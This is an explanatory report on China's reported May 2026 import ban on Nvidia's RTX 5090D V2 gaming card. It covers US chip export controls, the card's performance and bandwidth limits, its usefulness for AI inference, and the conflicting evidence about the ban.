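# China's May 2026 Import Ban on an Nvidia Gaming Chip

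## Background: the chips and the two governments' controls

On 15 May 2026, Chinese customs reportedly added the GeForce RTX 5090D V2, a graphics card for video games, to a list of banned goods. The American company Nvidia had made the card for China as a less powerful version of its top gaming model, to comply with US export controls, which forbid the sale of some products abroad or require a licence for it. The Financial Times broke the news in a story that Ars Technica also published, as *China banned RTX 5090D V2 while Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang was visiting* (2026). The Financial Times linked the ban to Beijing's wish to keep out Nvidia's chips, especially the less powerful versions, while Chinese chipmakers catch up.

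A gaming card is part of a dispute about AI because the same kind of chip also runs AI models, and because US rules had for years barred Nvidia from selling its strongest AI chips to China.

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, is the dominant designer of AI chips. Before the US controls tightened, it held about 95% of China's market for advanced chips, according to a Reuters report carried by Aaj News, *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Jensen Huang, its founder, ran the company until he resigned as chief executive on 12 November 2026, when Nvidia named its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim successor. Its main Chinese rival is Huawei, a telecommunications and electronics group that makes the Ascend line of AI chips. Another Chinese company, Cambricon, designs AI chips under the name Siyuan. *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges* (Gordon, 2025) reported that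 both Chinese companies had started to catch up with Nvidia, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

### Why one kind of chip serves games and AI

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a chip that does many calculations at once. It has thousands of small processing cores, as Stanford HAI's *What is a Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)?* explains. A computer's main processor has far fewer cores, but each is better at carrying out long, varied sequences of instructions.

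A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels, and a graphics card running a game has to calculate a colour for each of them, often sixty or more times a second. Most of those colours do not depend on one another, so the card's cores can calculate them in parallel.

Neural networks, the software behind today's AI, need much the same thing. A network consists of layers, and each layer takes in a list of numbers and turns it into another list. To get one number of the new list, the chip multiplies every input by a stored number called a weight and adds up the results:

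y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The next number in the list uses the same inputs with different weights, and the chip can calculate it without finishing the previous one first. The whole operation is called matrix multiplication, and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, says it is why GPUs are so useful for AI.

Nvidia says it invented the GPU in 1999, when the market for the chips was games. In 2006 it released CUDA, software that lets programmers use the chips for any kind of calculation. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on Nvidia GPUs, won a well-known image-recognition competition. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* describes a single underlying design for all the company's markets, with CUDA running on every GPU it makes. The gaming cards also contain tensor cores, circuits that Nvidia introduced in 2017 specifically for AI. A developer can therefore write an AI program on a gaming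 card and later move it to a data centre without starting again.

Gaming cards differ from data-centre chips mainly in their memory, connections to other chips and price. The distinction is unclear enough that France's competition authority has been asking whether gaming and data-centre GPUs are separate product categories, Nvidia told investors in its May 2026 quarterly filing. Workstation cards, which go into powerful desktop computers for engineers, designers and film studios, fall between the two.

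### Training, inference and memory

Training means building a model. The weights start as roughly random numbers. The computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right one, works out which way each weight should move to shrink the error, and shifts them all slightly. It repeats this across a vast body of text or images. Inference means using the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the computer only runs the user's question forward through the layers.

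Peddie (2025) writes in *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI* that engineers want hardware for training to do the most total work and have plenty of memory, while they want hardware for inference to give quick answers at low cost. A gaming card is a poor tool for training a leading model, which takes thousands of chips working together, but one good card is a decent tool for running a small model that somebody else has trained.

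A chip's usefulness depends on its memory and its links to other chips as well as its calculating power. Memory size limits how large a model the chip can hold on its own. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read from its memory each second, limits how fast a language model can produce text, because the model writes piece by piece and the chip has to reread the model's weights for each piece. A model too big for one chip has to be split across several, and slow links leave those chips idle while they wait for each other's results.

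Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, gives an idea of the proportions. It has 141 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, so it can read its whole memory about 34 times a second. If a model filled that memory and needed every weight for every step, the chip could write for a single user at roughly 34 pieces of text a second at most, however fast its processor. (Operators soften this limit by serving many users with each reading.)

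Data-centre chips reach such speeds with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in which layers of memory are stacked close to the processor, with thousands of connections running through them. *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the US controls from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives speeds of about 25 gigabytes a second for traditional memory and 3.35 terabytes a second for modern HBM. Gaming and workstation cards use ordinary graphics memory instead, which is much faster than a PC's main memory but much slower than the H200's.

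### The US controls from 2022 to summer 2025

The US controls began in August 2022, when the government announced that exports of Nvidia's best data-centre chips, the A100 and the H100, to China would need a licence. On 7 October the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, introduced general rules on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands, which both have large makers of such equipment, joined the effort to restrict it in January 2023, according to a timeline from Caixin Global (2025).

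The October 2022 rules applied to chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with links slowed to 400 and 300 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600. The slower links kept these sales legal for a year. CSIS judged that BIS had overestimated how much link speed would constrain buyers and underestimated what they could do with a large number of weaker chips.

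The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that route in October 2023. It dropped link speed as a test and controlled any chip that exceeded either the limit on processing power or a new limit on processing power relative to the chip's area. It also extended the controls to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so that a firm could not take delivery elsewhere. BIS set out the changes in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) and gave military reasons for them, saying that AI running on advanced chips could speed up planning and decisions in war and help with jamming and signals intelligence.

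The A800 and H800 now needed licences, and Nvidia said the RTX 4090, a gaming card, did too. BIS exempted most chips for consumer use but asked exporters of a few high-end gaming chips to notify it beforehand. Nvidia could therefore keep selling fast gaming cards in China if they stayed under the limits.

Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, publicly criticised Nvidia for designing around the rules. If the company produced another chip that let China do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nvidia then produced the H20, which the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, describes as a degraded H200. It rates the H200 as more than six times as powerful. But the H20 was a data-centre chip with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which made it more useful for inference than its processing power alone would suggest.

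In 2024 Washington also barred sales to China of HBM itself, covering HBM2E and newer versions. This affected Huawei, whose best AI processors relied on HBM2E from South Korea's Samsung. A January 2025 rule would have required licences for Nvidia's data-centre chips worldwide, but in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence too, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. This halted the trade until the summer. In July Huang announced that it would resume, and TechNode (2025) reported that Washington had granted approval. But Nvidia wrote on its blog that it was still applying for licences, which the government had assured it would grant. The first licences came in August, for certain products and customers, and US officials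 said they expected at least 15% of the revenue in return. By May 2026 they had published no regulation setting out this requirement.

The US now had a separate limit on memory bandwidth, and Nvidia's newer products for China had to stay under it. One of them was the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation card with ordinary graphics memory. Tom's Hardware puts its bandwidth just under the limit.

### Two permissions

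China can still block a chip that has a US export licence or is designed not to need one. Customs can stop the goods, and officials can tell companies not to order them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) have both given Chinese firms instructions of this sort about Nvidia. The instructions reflect China's policy of domestic substitution, the replacement of foreign chips with Chinese ones.

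By mid-May 2026, the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but none had received any, Aaj News reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told a Senate hearing in April that his department had licensed the exports but the Chinese government had not allowed the sale, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026). Nvidia told investors that it could not deliver a competitive data-centre product that both governments would approve. It could still ship gaming and workstation GPUs to China, because US controls did not cover them.

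The five Nvidia products relevant to this report belong to two generations of chip design, Hopper from 2022 and Blackwell, which Nvidia launched in 2024.

| Product | Generation | Intended use | Washington in mid-May 2026 | Beijing in mid-May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper | Data-centre AI; reduced for China | Required a licence; had granted some since August 2025 | Had told firms to stop buying it |
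| H200 | Hopper | Data-centre AI; full strength | Required a licence; had cleared about ten Chinese buyers | Was holding back purchases; no deliveries |
| RTX Pro 6000D | Blackwell | Workstations; reduced for China | Allowed it, as within the limits | Had told large firms in September 2025 to cancel orders |
| RTX 5090D V2 | Blackwell | Gaming; reduced for China | Allowed it, as within the limits | Had allowed sales since August 2025; banned imports on 15 May |
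| RTX Pro 5500 | Blackwell | Workstations | Not yet on the market | Not yet on the market |

The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA's RTX 5090D V2 imports* mentions Beijing's instructions on the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China told Alibaba and other companies to stop buying the 6000D after several companies had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands of the cards.

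The RTX Pro 5500 came out in September 2026 with 84 gigabytes of memory (Lilly, *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7*, 2026). Two weeks later, China's industry ministry (MIIT) was asking ByteDance, Alibaba and other large firms how many they planned to buy, a sign that it might allow the purchases, according to The News International's *China weighs allowing ByteDance, Alibaba to purchase new Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* (2026). The card complies with the US rules and is among the most powerful Nvidia products that Chinese companies can legally obtain, according to the same outlet's *China's Weimob turns to Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 for AI GPU cluster* (2026).

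None of that had happened by May. The RTX 5090D V2 was then the only one of the five products that Chinese buyers could get without either government objecting. It had been on sale in China for nine months when customs began to block it, according to Asia Times.

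## What happened on 15 May 2026 and how it is known

Most of the public evidence for the ban comes from one newspaper article. Zijing Wu and Michael Acton published it in the Financial Times on 19 May, four days after the event, according to Trivium China's *Beijing reportedly bans imports of some gaming chips* (2026), a briefing by a research firm that follows Chinese policy. The Chinese government had not announced a ban. Other outlets summarised the article, some loosely, and a Hong Kong hardware site published an account based on sources in the graphics-card trade.

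### The Financial Times report

According to Tom's Hardware's *China banned Nvidia 5090D V2 while CEO Jensen Huang was in town*, the Financial Times had a copy of a document confirming that the RTX 5090D V2 was on a list of banned goods at Chinese customs. Two sources "with knowledge of the matter" told the newspaper that the card was added on Friday 15 May. On this account, the exact day may depend on the two sources alone. *China blacklisted another Nvidia gaming chip during Huang's visit*, Zakomoldina's summary for the investment site Oninvest, credits the document and the sources together. Neither summary identifies the office that issued the document.

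This is fairly good evidence for a measure that a government has not announced. People are less likely to misremember a document than a conversation, and the two sources could confirm what this one meant. But outsiders cannot inspect the document or question the sources, so it is still accurate to say only that the ban was reported.

The article named one gaming card. Trivium China's headline says "some gaming chips", but its summary names only the RTX 5090D V2. The phrase "some Nvidia chips" is accurate only if it includes the H20 and the H200, and the summaries differ on how China was restricting those two. Zakomoldina writes that, according to the newspaper, both were already on the customs blacklist. Farhath (2026), in *Nvidia Faces Fresh China Hurdle As Beijing Reportedly Banned Nvidia's Gaming Chip*, writes only that they are "also restricted for use in China", which could mean only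 that companies were told not to buy them. Zakomoldina's English text is a machine translation checked by an editor, so its exact wording is weak evidence.

An earlier report makes her version plausible. In January 2026, the Chinese service of the German broadcaster DW published *消息人士：中国海关不允许英伟达H200芯片入境* ("Sources: Chinese customs not allowing Nvidia H200 chips to enter"). Customs was reportedly stopping the H200 four months before it stopped the gaming card. It is unclear whether customs was using the same list in January.

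### The account from the graphics-card trade

HKEPC, a Hong Kong hardware site, got its information from companies that handle the cards. *China Slams the Door on NVIDIA's RTX 5090 D v2*, Mujtaba's article for the hardware site Wccftech, quotes HKEPC's report at length in English. According to the report, Chinese customs had told manufacturers that it would not approve the card "for processing", so the card could not enter the country. Customs had also told logistics companies that it would issue no import permits for the card. The English text refers to the manufacturers as motherboard makers, but *Second best not good enough, says China* (Peddie, 2026) describes them as graphics card makers. That makes more sense, because Nvidia supplies the chips and partner companies build and sell most of the finished cards.

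Peddie credits HKEPC with reporting the ban first. If he is right, HKEPC cannot have copied the Financial Times, and the two stories support each other, since one is based on a customs document and the other on companies that had heard from customs. Their sources may still overlap, because a card maker or shipper that had received a notice could also have spoken to the newspaper. HKEPC attributed the ban to market rumours and was still checking the details with several sources when Peddie wrote.

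HKEPC reported that the ban had caught Nvidia off guard and that one manufacturer did not know why customs had imposed it. Because Nvidia made the card only for China, sellers could not simply send blocked stock to another country. Peddie states as fact that Nvidia received no advance notice, but Nvidia has not confirmed this publicly.

### A list or a refusal of permits

The Next Web wrote that China "stopped granting import permits" for the card on 15 May. It credited the Financial Times, but the other summaries of that article describe a list of banned goods and do not mention permits. The permit wording is much closer to HKEPC's, so The Next Web probably combined the two reports.

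The two descriptions are compatible, because customs could put a product on an internal list and then refuse the paperwork to anyone who tried to import it. A newspaper with a copy of the list and a shipping company with a rejected application would then be describing the same measure. The evidence for the listing is stronger, since the Financial Times had a document.

Importers cannot bring in the card whether officials have banned it or are refusing permits for it. The difference would matter more if officials decided to ease the restriction. A product ban applies to everybody until officials remove the product from the list, whereas they could start granting permits to a few chosen buyers, possibly without anyone outside the trade noticing.

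### During the visit or after it

Accounts also differ on whether the ban came during the American visit or just after it. Trump's state visit officially ran from 13 to 15 May, according to a Shenzhen trade bulletin, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). Asia Times reports that customs began blocking the card on 15 May, the day the delegation left. Tom's Hardware reports that the ban came before Trump and Huang had left. The Next Web's headline places Huang in Beijing at the time, but the same article later calls the ban Beijing's first visible enforcement step since the summit ended.

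None of these accounts gives an hour, so the evidence shows only that customs changed the list on the last day of the visit. It may have done so in the morning, while the delegation was still in Beijing, or in the evening, after the delegation had left. The date of the listing also does not show when officials decided on it, which could have been that morning or weeks earlier. This uncertainty limits what anyone can conclude from the timing about Beijing's motives.

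A third date, 20 May, appears in a trade database discussed below. It is the date of the press reports.

### What nobody has disclosed

The legal basis for the ban is unknown. China's customs administration had not issued a formal notice when The Next Web published its article on 21 May. The article suggested a national-security review, competition grounds, or enforcement of the policy on which chips Chinese companies should buy, but had no evidence favoring one over the others. The Financial Times' explanation, that Beijing wants to keep out downgraded Nvidia chips, may well be correct, but no Chinese official has given it publicly.

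It is also unclear how long the ban is meant to last, or what it means for cards already in China. An import ban does not by itself stop shops from selling stock that has cleared customs. However, Mujtaba, summarizing HKEPC, writes that importing retailers are denied a "sales permit" as well as clearance, which could affect trade within China. The passages he quotes from HKEPC mention only entry into China, so this may be a loose paraphrase.

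It is also unclear whether the ban covers parts, such as bare chips imported to be built into cards at a factory in China. HKEPC's phrase about approval "for processing" might refer to this kind of import or only to handling the customs paperwork. If the ban covers only finished cards, factories in China could keep making them as long as Nvidia supplied the chips.

Nobody has published the whole list, so other models could be on it. Peddie writes that the ban applies only to the RTX 5090D V2, and HKEPC's sources mentioned no other card. Asia Times and Peddie both report that Chinese buyers could still get the RTX 5080, the next model down, so Beijing had not banned Nvidia's gaming cards in general.

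### Official silence

Zakomoldina reports that Chinese customs and Nvidia did not respond to the Financial Times' questions. Tom's Hardware also asked Nvidia for comment and had received no reply when it published its article. According to The Next Web, Nvidia had confirmed that Huang was part of the delegation but had made no public statement about the ban. No statement from China's foreign ministry has been found.

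Chinese-language sources do little to settle the matter. The Shenzhen bulletin is a weekly publication on trade measures that a city trade-promotion centre produces for companies. The contents page of its 25 May issue, published ten days after the reported listing, has two items under China, on the results of trade talks with the United States and with Russia, and nothing about the card. This is weak evidence against a ban, because the bulletin covers measures that governments have made public and would not include an internal customs list.

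Asia Times quotes a columnist for Kdnet, a news outlet based in Hainan, China, who treats the ban as fact and discusses what it means for AI developers. The quoted passages contain no new evidence of the ban. HKEPC's report is still the most useful Chinese-language source because it drew on companies that import and build the cards.

### A denial, and the ban's present status

The one clear denial came from Colorful, a Chinese graphics card manufacturer that makes the RTX 5090D V2. In early June, it exhibited a new version of the card at Computex, a computer trade show in Taipei. When Wccftech asked about the ban, Colorful replied that China had made no such decision and that the company was still making and selling the card, according to *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026), published on 5 June.

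As a large Chinese manufacturer, Colorful would probably have heard if customs had been warning card makers, as HKEPC reported. But the company was also promoting a new version of the card, so it had an interest in telling customers that they could still buy one. Mujtaba does not name the person who gave Colorful's answer.

Colorful's continued sales are consistent with an import ban. It could have been using chips or selling cards that had entered China before 15 May, or importing parts that the ban did not cover. Its statement that there had been no decision is harder to reconcile with the Financial Times' document. Customs might have listed the card without telling every manufacturer, or relaxed the measure within three weeks. Colorful might also have been wrong, or unwilling to discuss the subject at a trade show. The denial is a good reason to doubt that the ban had stopped production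 and sales by early June, but a weaker reason to doubt that customs listed the card, since an unnamed representative's remark is weaker evidence than a document and two sources.

Global Trade Alert, a database of government measures that affect international trade, has the later-dated entry and treats the reported ban as real. *Government reportedly restricts the import of Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 gaming chips* (2026) classifies the ban as an import-related non-tariff measure "nes" ("not elsewhere specified"), a label for measures that fit none of the database's more specific types. The field for the kind of instrument, such as a quota or a licensing rule, reads "Instrument unclear". The entry describes the measure as national in scope and specific to one firm.

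The entry gives 20 May as the date of implementation, but its description shows that this was the day the news was reported. 15 May is the better date for the event itself. Global Trade Alert lists the measure as "in force", with no revocation date, and rates it "certainly harmful", its label for measures that almost certainly discriminate against foreign businesses. It also records that the ban was not announced as temporary, but this reveals little about how long Beijing meant it to last, because Beijing had not announced the ban at all.

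Global Trade Alert last updated the entry on 22 May, two weeks before Colorful's denial, so "in force" describes the ban's status in the first week after the listing. The English-language press does not appear to have reported since then that customs has removed the RTX 5090D V2 from the list. In September, Beijing signalled approval for a different card, the RTX Pro 5500, but this did not lift the ban on the RTX 5090D V2. As of early December 2026, the RTX 5090D V2 is probably still on the list, but there is no recent evidence of how strictly customs enforces the ban.

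## The banned card: its design and its use for AI

The RTX 5090D V2 was Nvidia's second attempt at an RTX 5090 that it could sell in China without a US licence. For the first, the RTX 5090D of January 2025, Nvidia slowed the chip's AI calculations. The US government introduced a limit on memory bandwidth that spring, and Nvidia then also cut the memory by a quarter. The V2 was almost as good for games as the original RTX 5090 and could still run language models of a useful size.

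### The limit on calculating power

US controls measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can do each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is the basic step of matrix multiplication. Chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the same as the TOPS (trillions of operations per second) on a data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does a chip that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.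 If a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts.

A chip not designed or marketed for data centres is exempt if its TPP is below 4,800. If its TPP is 4,800 or more, the exporter needs a licence or has to qualify for an exception.

NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090*, the product page for the original card, advertises 3,352 "AI TOPS". That number needs two adjustments before it can go into the formula. It applies to 4-bit numbers, the smallest the chip can handle, so the bit length is 4. It also appears to assume sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips weights that are zero and so doubles its nominal speed. The US rule counts only dense arithmetic, in which the chip skips nothing, so the advertised figure has to be halved:

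RTX 5090: 3,352 ÷ 2 × 4 = 6,704

RTX 5090D: 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750

The original card is far over the threshold, and the Chinese version is about 1% under it.

Nvidia's product page does not mention sparsity, so the evidence for halving has to come from elsewhere. A hardware database, *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture GPUs List*, labels the peak AI figures of related laptop chips as 4-bit and sparse. The RTX 5090D is better evidence, because without the halving its TPP would be 9,500, nearly twice the threshold, and Nvidia would have had no reason to choose 2,375. The RTX 5090's TPP also comes out the same at 8 bits. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* puts the card at 1,676 trillion operations, and half of that times 8 is again 6,704.

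The same method gives the previous generation's RTX 4090 a TPP of 5,284, based on Tom's Hardware's figure of 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia said in 2023 that this card needed a licence. For China, the company made an RTX 4090D with 456 of the 4090's 512 tensor cores and the same clock speed, according to HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions*, which lowers the TPP to about 4,706. The threshold stayed the same as the chips got faster, so Nvidia had to cut the RTX 4090's AI speed by 9% to get under it, but the RTX 5090's by 28%. Nvidia has warned investors that export controls may affect its gaming cards more as they get faster.

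Nvidia slowed the RTX 5090D in a different way. The card has the same 680 tensor cores as the RTX 5090 and runs at the same clock speed. Peddie writes that Nvidia locked the rate of the later V2, which has the same AI speed, in firmware, the software built into the card. The advertised speeds are consistent with such a lock. The RTX 5090's speed works out to 2,048 operations per tensor core per clock cycle, a power of two, as one would expect of a circuit. The RTX 5090D's works out to about 1,451, which looks like a cap Nvidia chose to meet the rule.

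The card also avoided the strictest controls because it was a gaming product. Data-centre chips face a further test, performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls under the strictest controls if its density is 5.92 or more. The RTX 5090D's chip measures 750 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.3. Had Nvidia marketed the same chip for data centres, it would have needed a licence. The exemption depends on how the maker designs and markets the chip, so the cards kept their classification even if a Chinese company put them in a server room. Separate US rules on military and blacklisted buyers could still apply.

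### Whether the first RTX 5090D was sold in China

Most of the evidence suggests that the RTX 5090D reached Chinese buyers. Notebookcheck's *Chinese gamers now have no access to RTX 5090* gives January 2025 as the launch date. The manufacturer Gigabyte's *GeForce RTX 5090 D GAMING 32G* is an ordinary Chinese product page for the card, with a four-year warranty. In May 2025, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Suspends RTX 5090D Shipments in China amid U.S. Export Curbs* relayed a report from the Chinese outlet Mydrivers that some models from Galax, MSI and Gigabyte were still on the shelves. Asia Times suggests otherwise, writing that Nvidia planned the card for China "but Washington blocked that shipment as well".

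The card was therefore on sale for at least about three months before supplies stopped. A Taiwanese hardware site reported in *連降規版都不給你用!NVIDIA 全面停止中國 RTX 5090D 顯卡出貨* ("Not even the cut-down version for you! NVIDIA halts all shipments of the RTX 5090D in China") that Nvidia stopped supplying the chip at the start of the second quarter and cancelled orders that card makers had already placed. Mydrivers reported that there was no official sales ban. Asia Times is probably right that US policy ended the card's sale, but wrong if it means that sales never began.

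### The limit on memory bandwidth

Mydrivers did not know why Nvidia had stopped, but suggested that the card's computing power or memory bandwidth might still be too high. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* lists the V2 at 2,375 AI TOPS, the same as the first version. Nvidia changed the memory instead, so memory bandwidth was almost certainly the problem.

The US limit on memory bandwidth is less certain. In its April 2025 securities filing, NVIDIA gave the H20's bandwidth as the standard for other chips. The H20's bandwidth is 4 terabytes a second, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia To Launch Cheaper Blackwell AI Chip For China*. The RTX 5090D has less than half of that, so it would have been within a limit set at the H20's level.

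The trade press reported much lower limits. TechPowerUp, citing the hardware site BenchLife, says a chip needs a licence if its memory bandwidth reaches 1,400 gigabytes a second or its input and output bandwidth reaches 1,100. The Taiwanese article adds a limit of 1,700 for the two together. There is no official text to check these numbers against, because the US government seems to have sent the requirement to Nvidia and its rival AMD in private letters, according to *Key Takeaways from New BIS Restrictions on AI Chips to China* by the law firm Miller & Chevalier. The same Reuters report says the investment bank Jefferies estimated the cap on memory bandwidth at 1,700 to 1,800 gigabytes a second.

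Nvidia's later products fit the 1,400 figure better. The V2 has a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes a second, and Tom's Hardware puts the RTX Pro 6000D at about 1,398. Nvidia probably would not have reduced the bandwidth so far if it could have sold cards with 1,700. Jefferies' estimate is close to the reported limit on the combined total, so the bank may have confused the two limits.

The bandwidth of a graphics card depends on the number of data lines between the processor and its memory, and on the speed of each line. The first RTX 5090D has 512 lines, and the V2 has 384. Each carries 28 gigabits a second, as the data sheet MSI's *GeForce RTX 5090 D v2 24G VENTUS 3X OC* (2025) confirms for the V2. Dividing by eight turns bits into bytes:

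RTX 5090D: 512 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,792 gigabytes a second

RTX 5090D V2: 384 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,344 gigabytes a second

The older card has 16 memory chips, each providing 2 gigabytes of capacity and 112 gigabytes a second of bandwidth. The V2 has 12. A thirteenth would have raised its bandwidth to 1,456 gigabytes a second, over the reported limit, so the limit on bandwidth also reduced the card's memory capacity by a quarter. In theory, Nvidia could have kept all 16 chips and run them at three-quarters speed. The card would then have had the same bandwidth but 32 gigabytes of memory instead of 24, making it better for AI.

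The V2 is also under the reported limit of 1,700 gigabytes a second on the combined total. It connects to the rest of the computer through a standard PCI Express slot, which carries roughly 128 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. Adding this to the memory bandwidth gives about 1,470 gigabytes a second.

Tom's Hardware compares the three cards side by side. The TPP figures in the table below are the ones calculated above.

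| | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090D | RTX 5090D V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | January 2025 | January 2025 | August 2025 |
| Launch price | $1,999 | $2,299 | $2,299 |
| General processing cores | 21,760 | 21,760 | 21,760 |
| Advertised AI TOPS | 3,352 | 2,375 | 2,375 |
| TPP (threshold: 4,800) | 6,704 | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Memory | 32GB | 32GB | 24GB |
| Memory bandwidth (reported limit: 1,400) | 1,792GB/s | 1,792GB/s | 1,344GB/s |
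| Maximum power | 575W | 575W | 575W |

### Why AI developers bought a gaming card

Nvidia sold the V2 to gamers and 3D artists, but AI developers in China bought it too, according to Tom's Hardware's summary of the Financial Times report. They could not get Nvidia's Blackwell data-centre chips, and the V2 was a Blackwell product that needed no licence. It ran the same CUDA software as those chips and, at the official price, cost about as much as a good laptop.

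Whether it was any use to them depends mainly on the size of the model. Developers give this as a number of parameters, nearly all of which are weights. They often publish the weights as 16-bit numbers, and users can round them to 4 bits with some loss of accuracy. The memory a model needs, in bytes, is the number of parameters times the bits for each, divided by eight. For a model with 32 billion parameters at 4 bits:

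32 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16GB

This fits on one V2 and leaves 8 gigabytes for the text of the conversation and other working data. An RTX 5080, the next card down, has only 16 gigabytes in all, so the weights would fill it and leave no room to work. A model with 70 billion parameters needs 35 gigabytes. That is too much for a single V2, and also for the 32 gigabytes of the full RTX 5090, but two V2s have 48 gigabytes between them. (The RTX Pro 5500, the workstation card of September 2026, could hold the model on its own.)

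Memory bandwidth limits the card's speed, as it does for the H200. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the V2 can produce at most 1,344 ÷ 16 = 84 pieces of text a second for a single user. The RTX 5090 and the first RTX 5090D can reach 112, and the H200, at 4,800 gigabytes a second, could reach 300. Nvidia's first cut, made to satisfy the TPP threshold, did not lower the maximum speed, but the second cut lowered it by a quarter.

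Two V2s running the 70-billion model would manage about 38 pieces a second if each card held half of the layers and waited for the other to finish. If they split every layer and worked at the same time, the ceiling would be about 77, less the time they spent exchanging results. In practice all these speeds are lower, since no card reaches its full bandwidth all the time. (The calculation also assumes a standard model. Some newer designs use only part of their weights for each piece of text and so run faster.)

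The two-card setup may not work. In spring 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts RTX 5090D deliveries in China* reported that the first RTX 5090D had lost the ability to work alongside other cards. If that was right and the V2 has the same restriction, buyers would have to work around it or keep to models that fit on one card. However, The Next Web reports that Chinese AI buyers could put the V2 in racks "at scale" for training and inference, though it names no company that did.

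For inference, this is believable even if the cards cannot work together. A company can put a full copy of a 32-billion-parameter model on each card and send each user to a free card, so the cards don't need to exchange data. When one card serves many users at once, it does more calculation each time it reads the weights, so its lower AI speed starts to matter as well as its memory bandwidth.

### What the card lacks for large training runs

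Training takes much more memory than inference. Besides the weights, the computer has to store the correction for each weight and a record of earlier corrections. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, not counting the training data passing through the network. Training the 32-billion-parameter model, which a single V2 can run, would therefore take about 512 gigabytes, or at least 22 V2s.

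Those cards would also have to exchange data constantly, since each works on different examples and they have to combine their corrections after every step. Nvidia's data-centre chips do this over NVLink, a fast direct connection between GPUs. The product page for the RTX 5090 lists no NVLink, so gaming cards have to use the PCI Express slot. The slot carries 128 gigabytes a second, less than a third of the 400 that Nvidia left on the H800, the data-centre chip it slowed down for China in 2022. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

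The gap to Nvidia's best data-centre chips is wider still. Slides by Nvidia's Marc Blackstein in *RTX 5090* (2025) show a Blackwell Ultra chip with 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and up to 8 terabytes a second of bandwidth, and a rack that joins 72 of these chips. Each chip has twelve times the V2's memory and up to six times its bandwidth. Nvidia rates the chip at 15,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second, while the V2 does about 1,190 trillion.

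The V2 can run models of around 30 billion parameters, which are useful for a good deal of commercial work, so Peddie goes too far in concluding that its memory makes it "unsuitable for serious AI training or inference workloads". He is right that it is unsuitable for training a leading model, but developers can use it for smaller kinds of training. For example, they can add a small set of weights to a finished model and train only those, which takes far less memory than training the whole model. This may be what the Kdnet columnist quoted by Asia Times meant when he wrote that many Chinese AI developers used the V2 for training as well as inference.

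### Measured performance

When the V2 came out, the Chinese review site Expreview tested it against the first RTX 5090D. In games the V2 was only 1–2% slower, even at 4K resolution (Khan, *China-Exclusive RTX 5090 D V2 Benchmarks Reveal 2% Slower Gaming Performance*). Tom's Hardware's *Early RTX 5090D V2 benchmarks* likewise found a gap of no more than 2.2% in some games. The gap was larger in 3D rendering, at 10% to 19% in three scenes in the program Blender and about 7% to 20% in V-Ray, another renderer.

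In tests with the language models Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the V2 was up to 10% slower. Its lower bandwidth is a likelier cause than its smaller memory, which Khan blames, because a model that no longer fitted on the card would have slowed down by much more than 10%. On bandwidth alone, the V2 should have been 25% slower, so something else must have limited the cards for part of the time. This may have been the time spent reading the user's prompt, which depends mostly on computing power, and the two cards have the same computing power.

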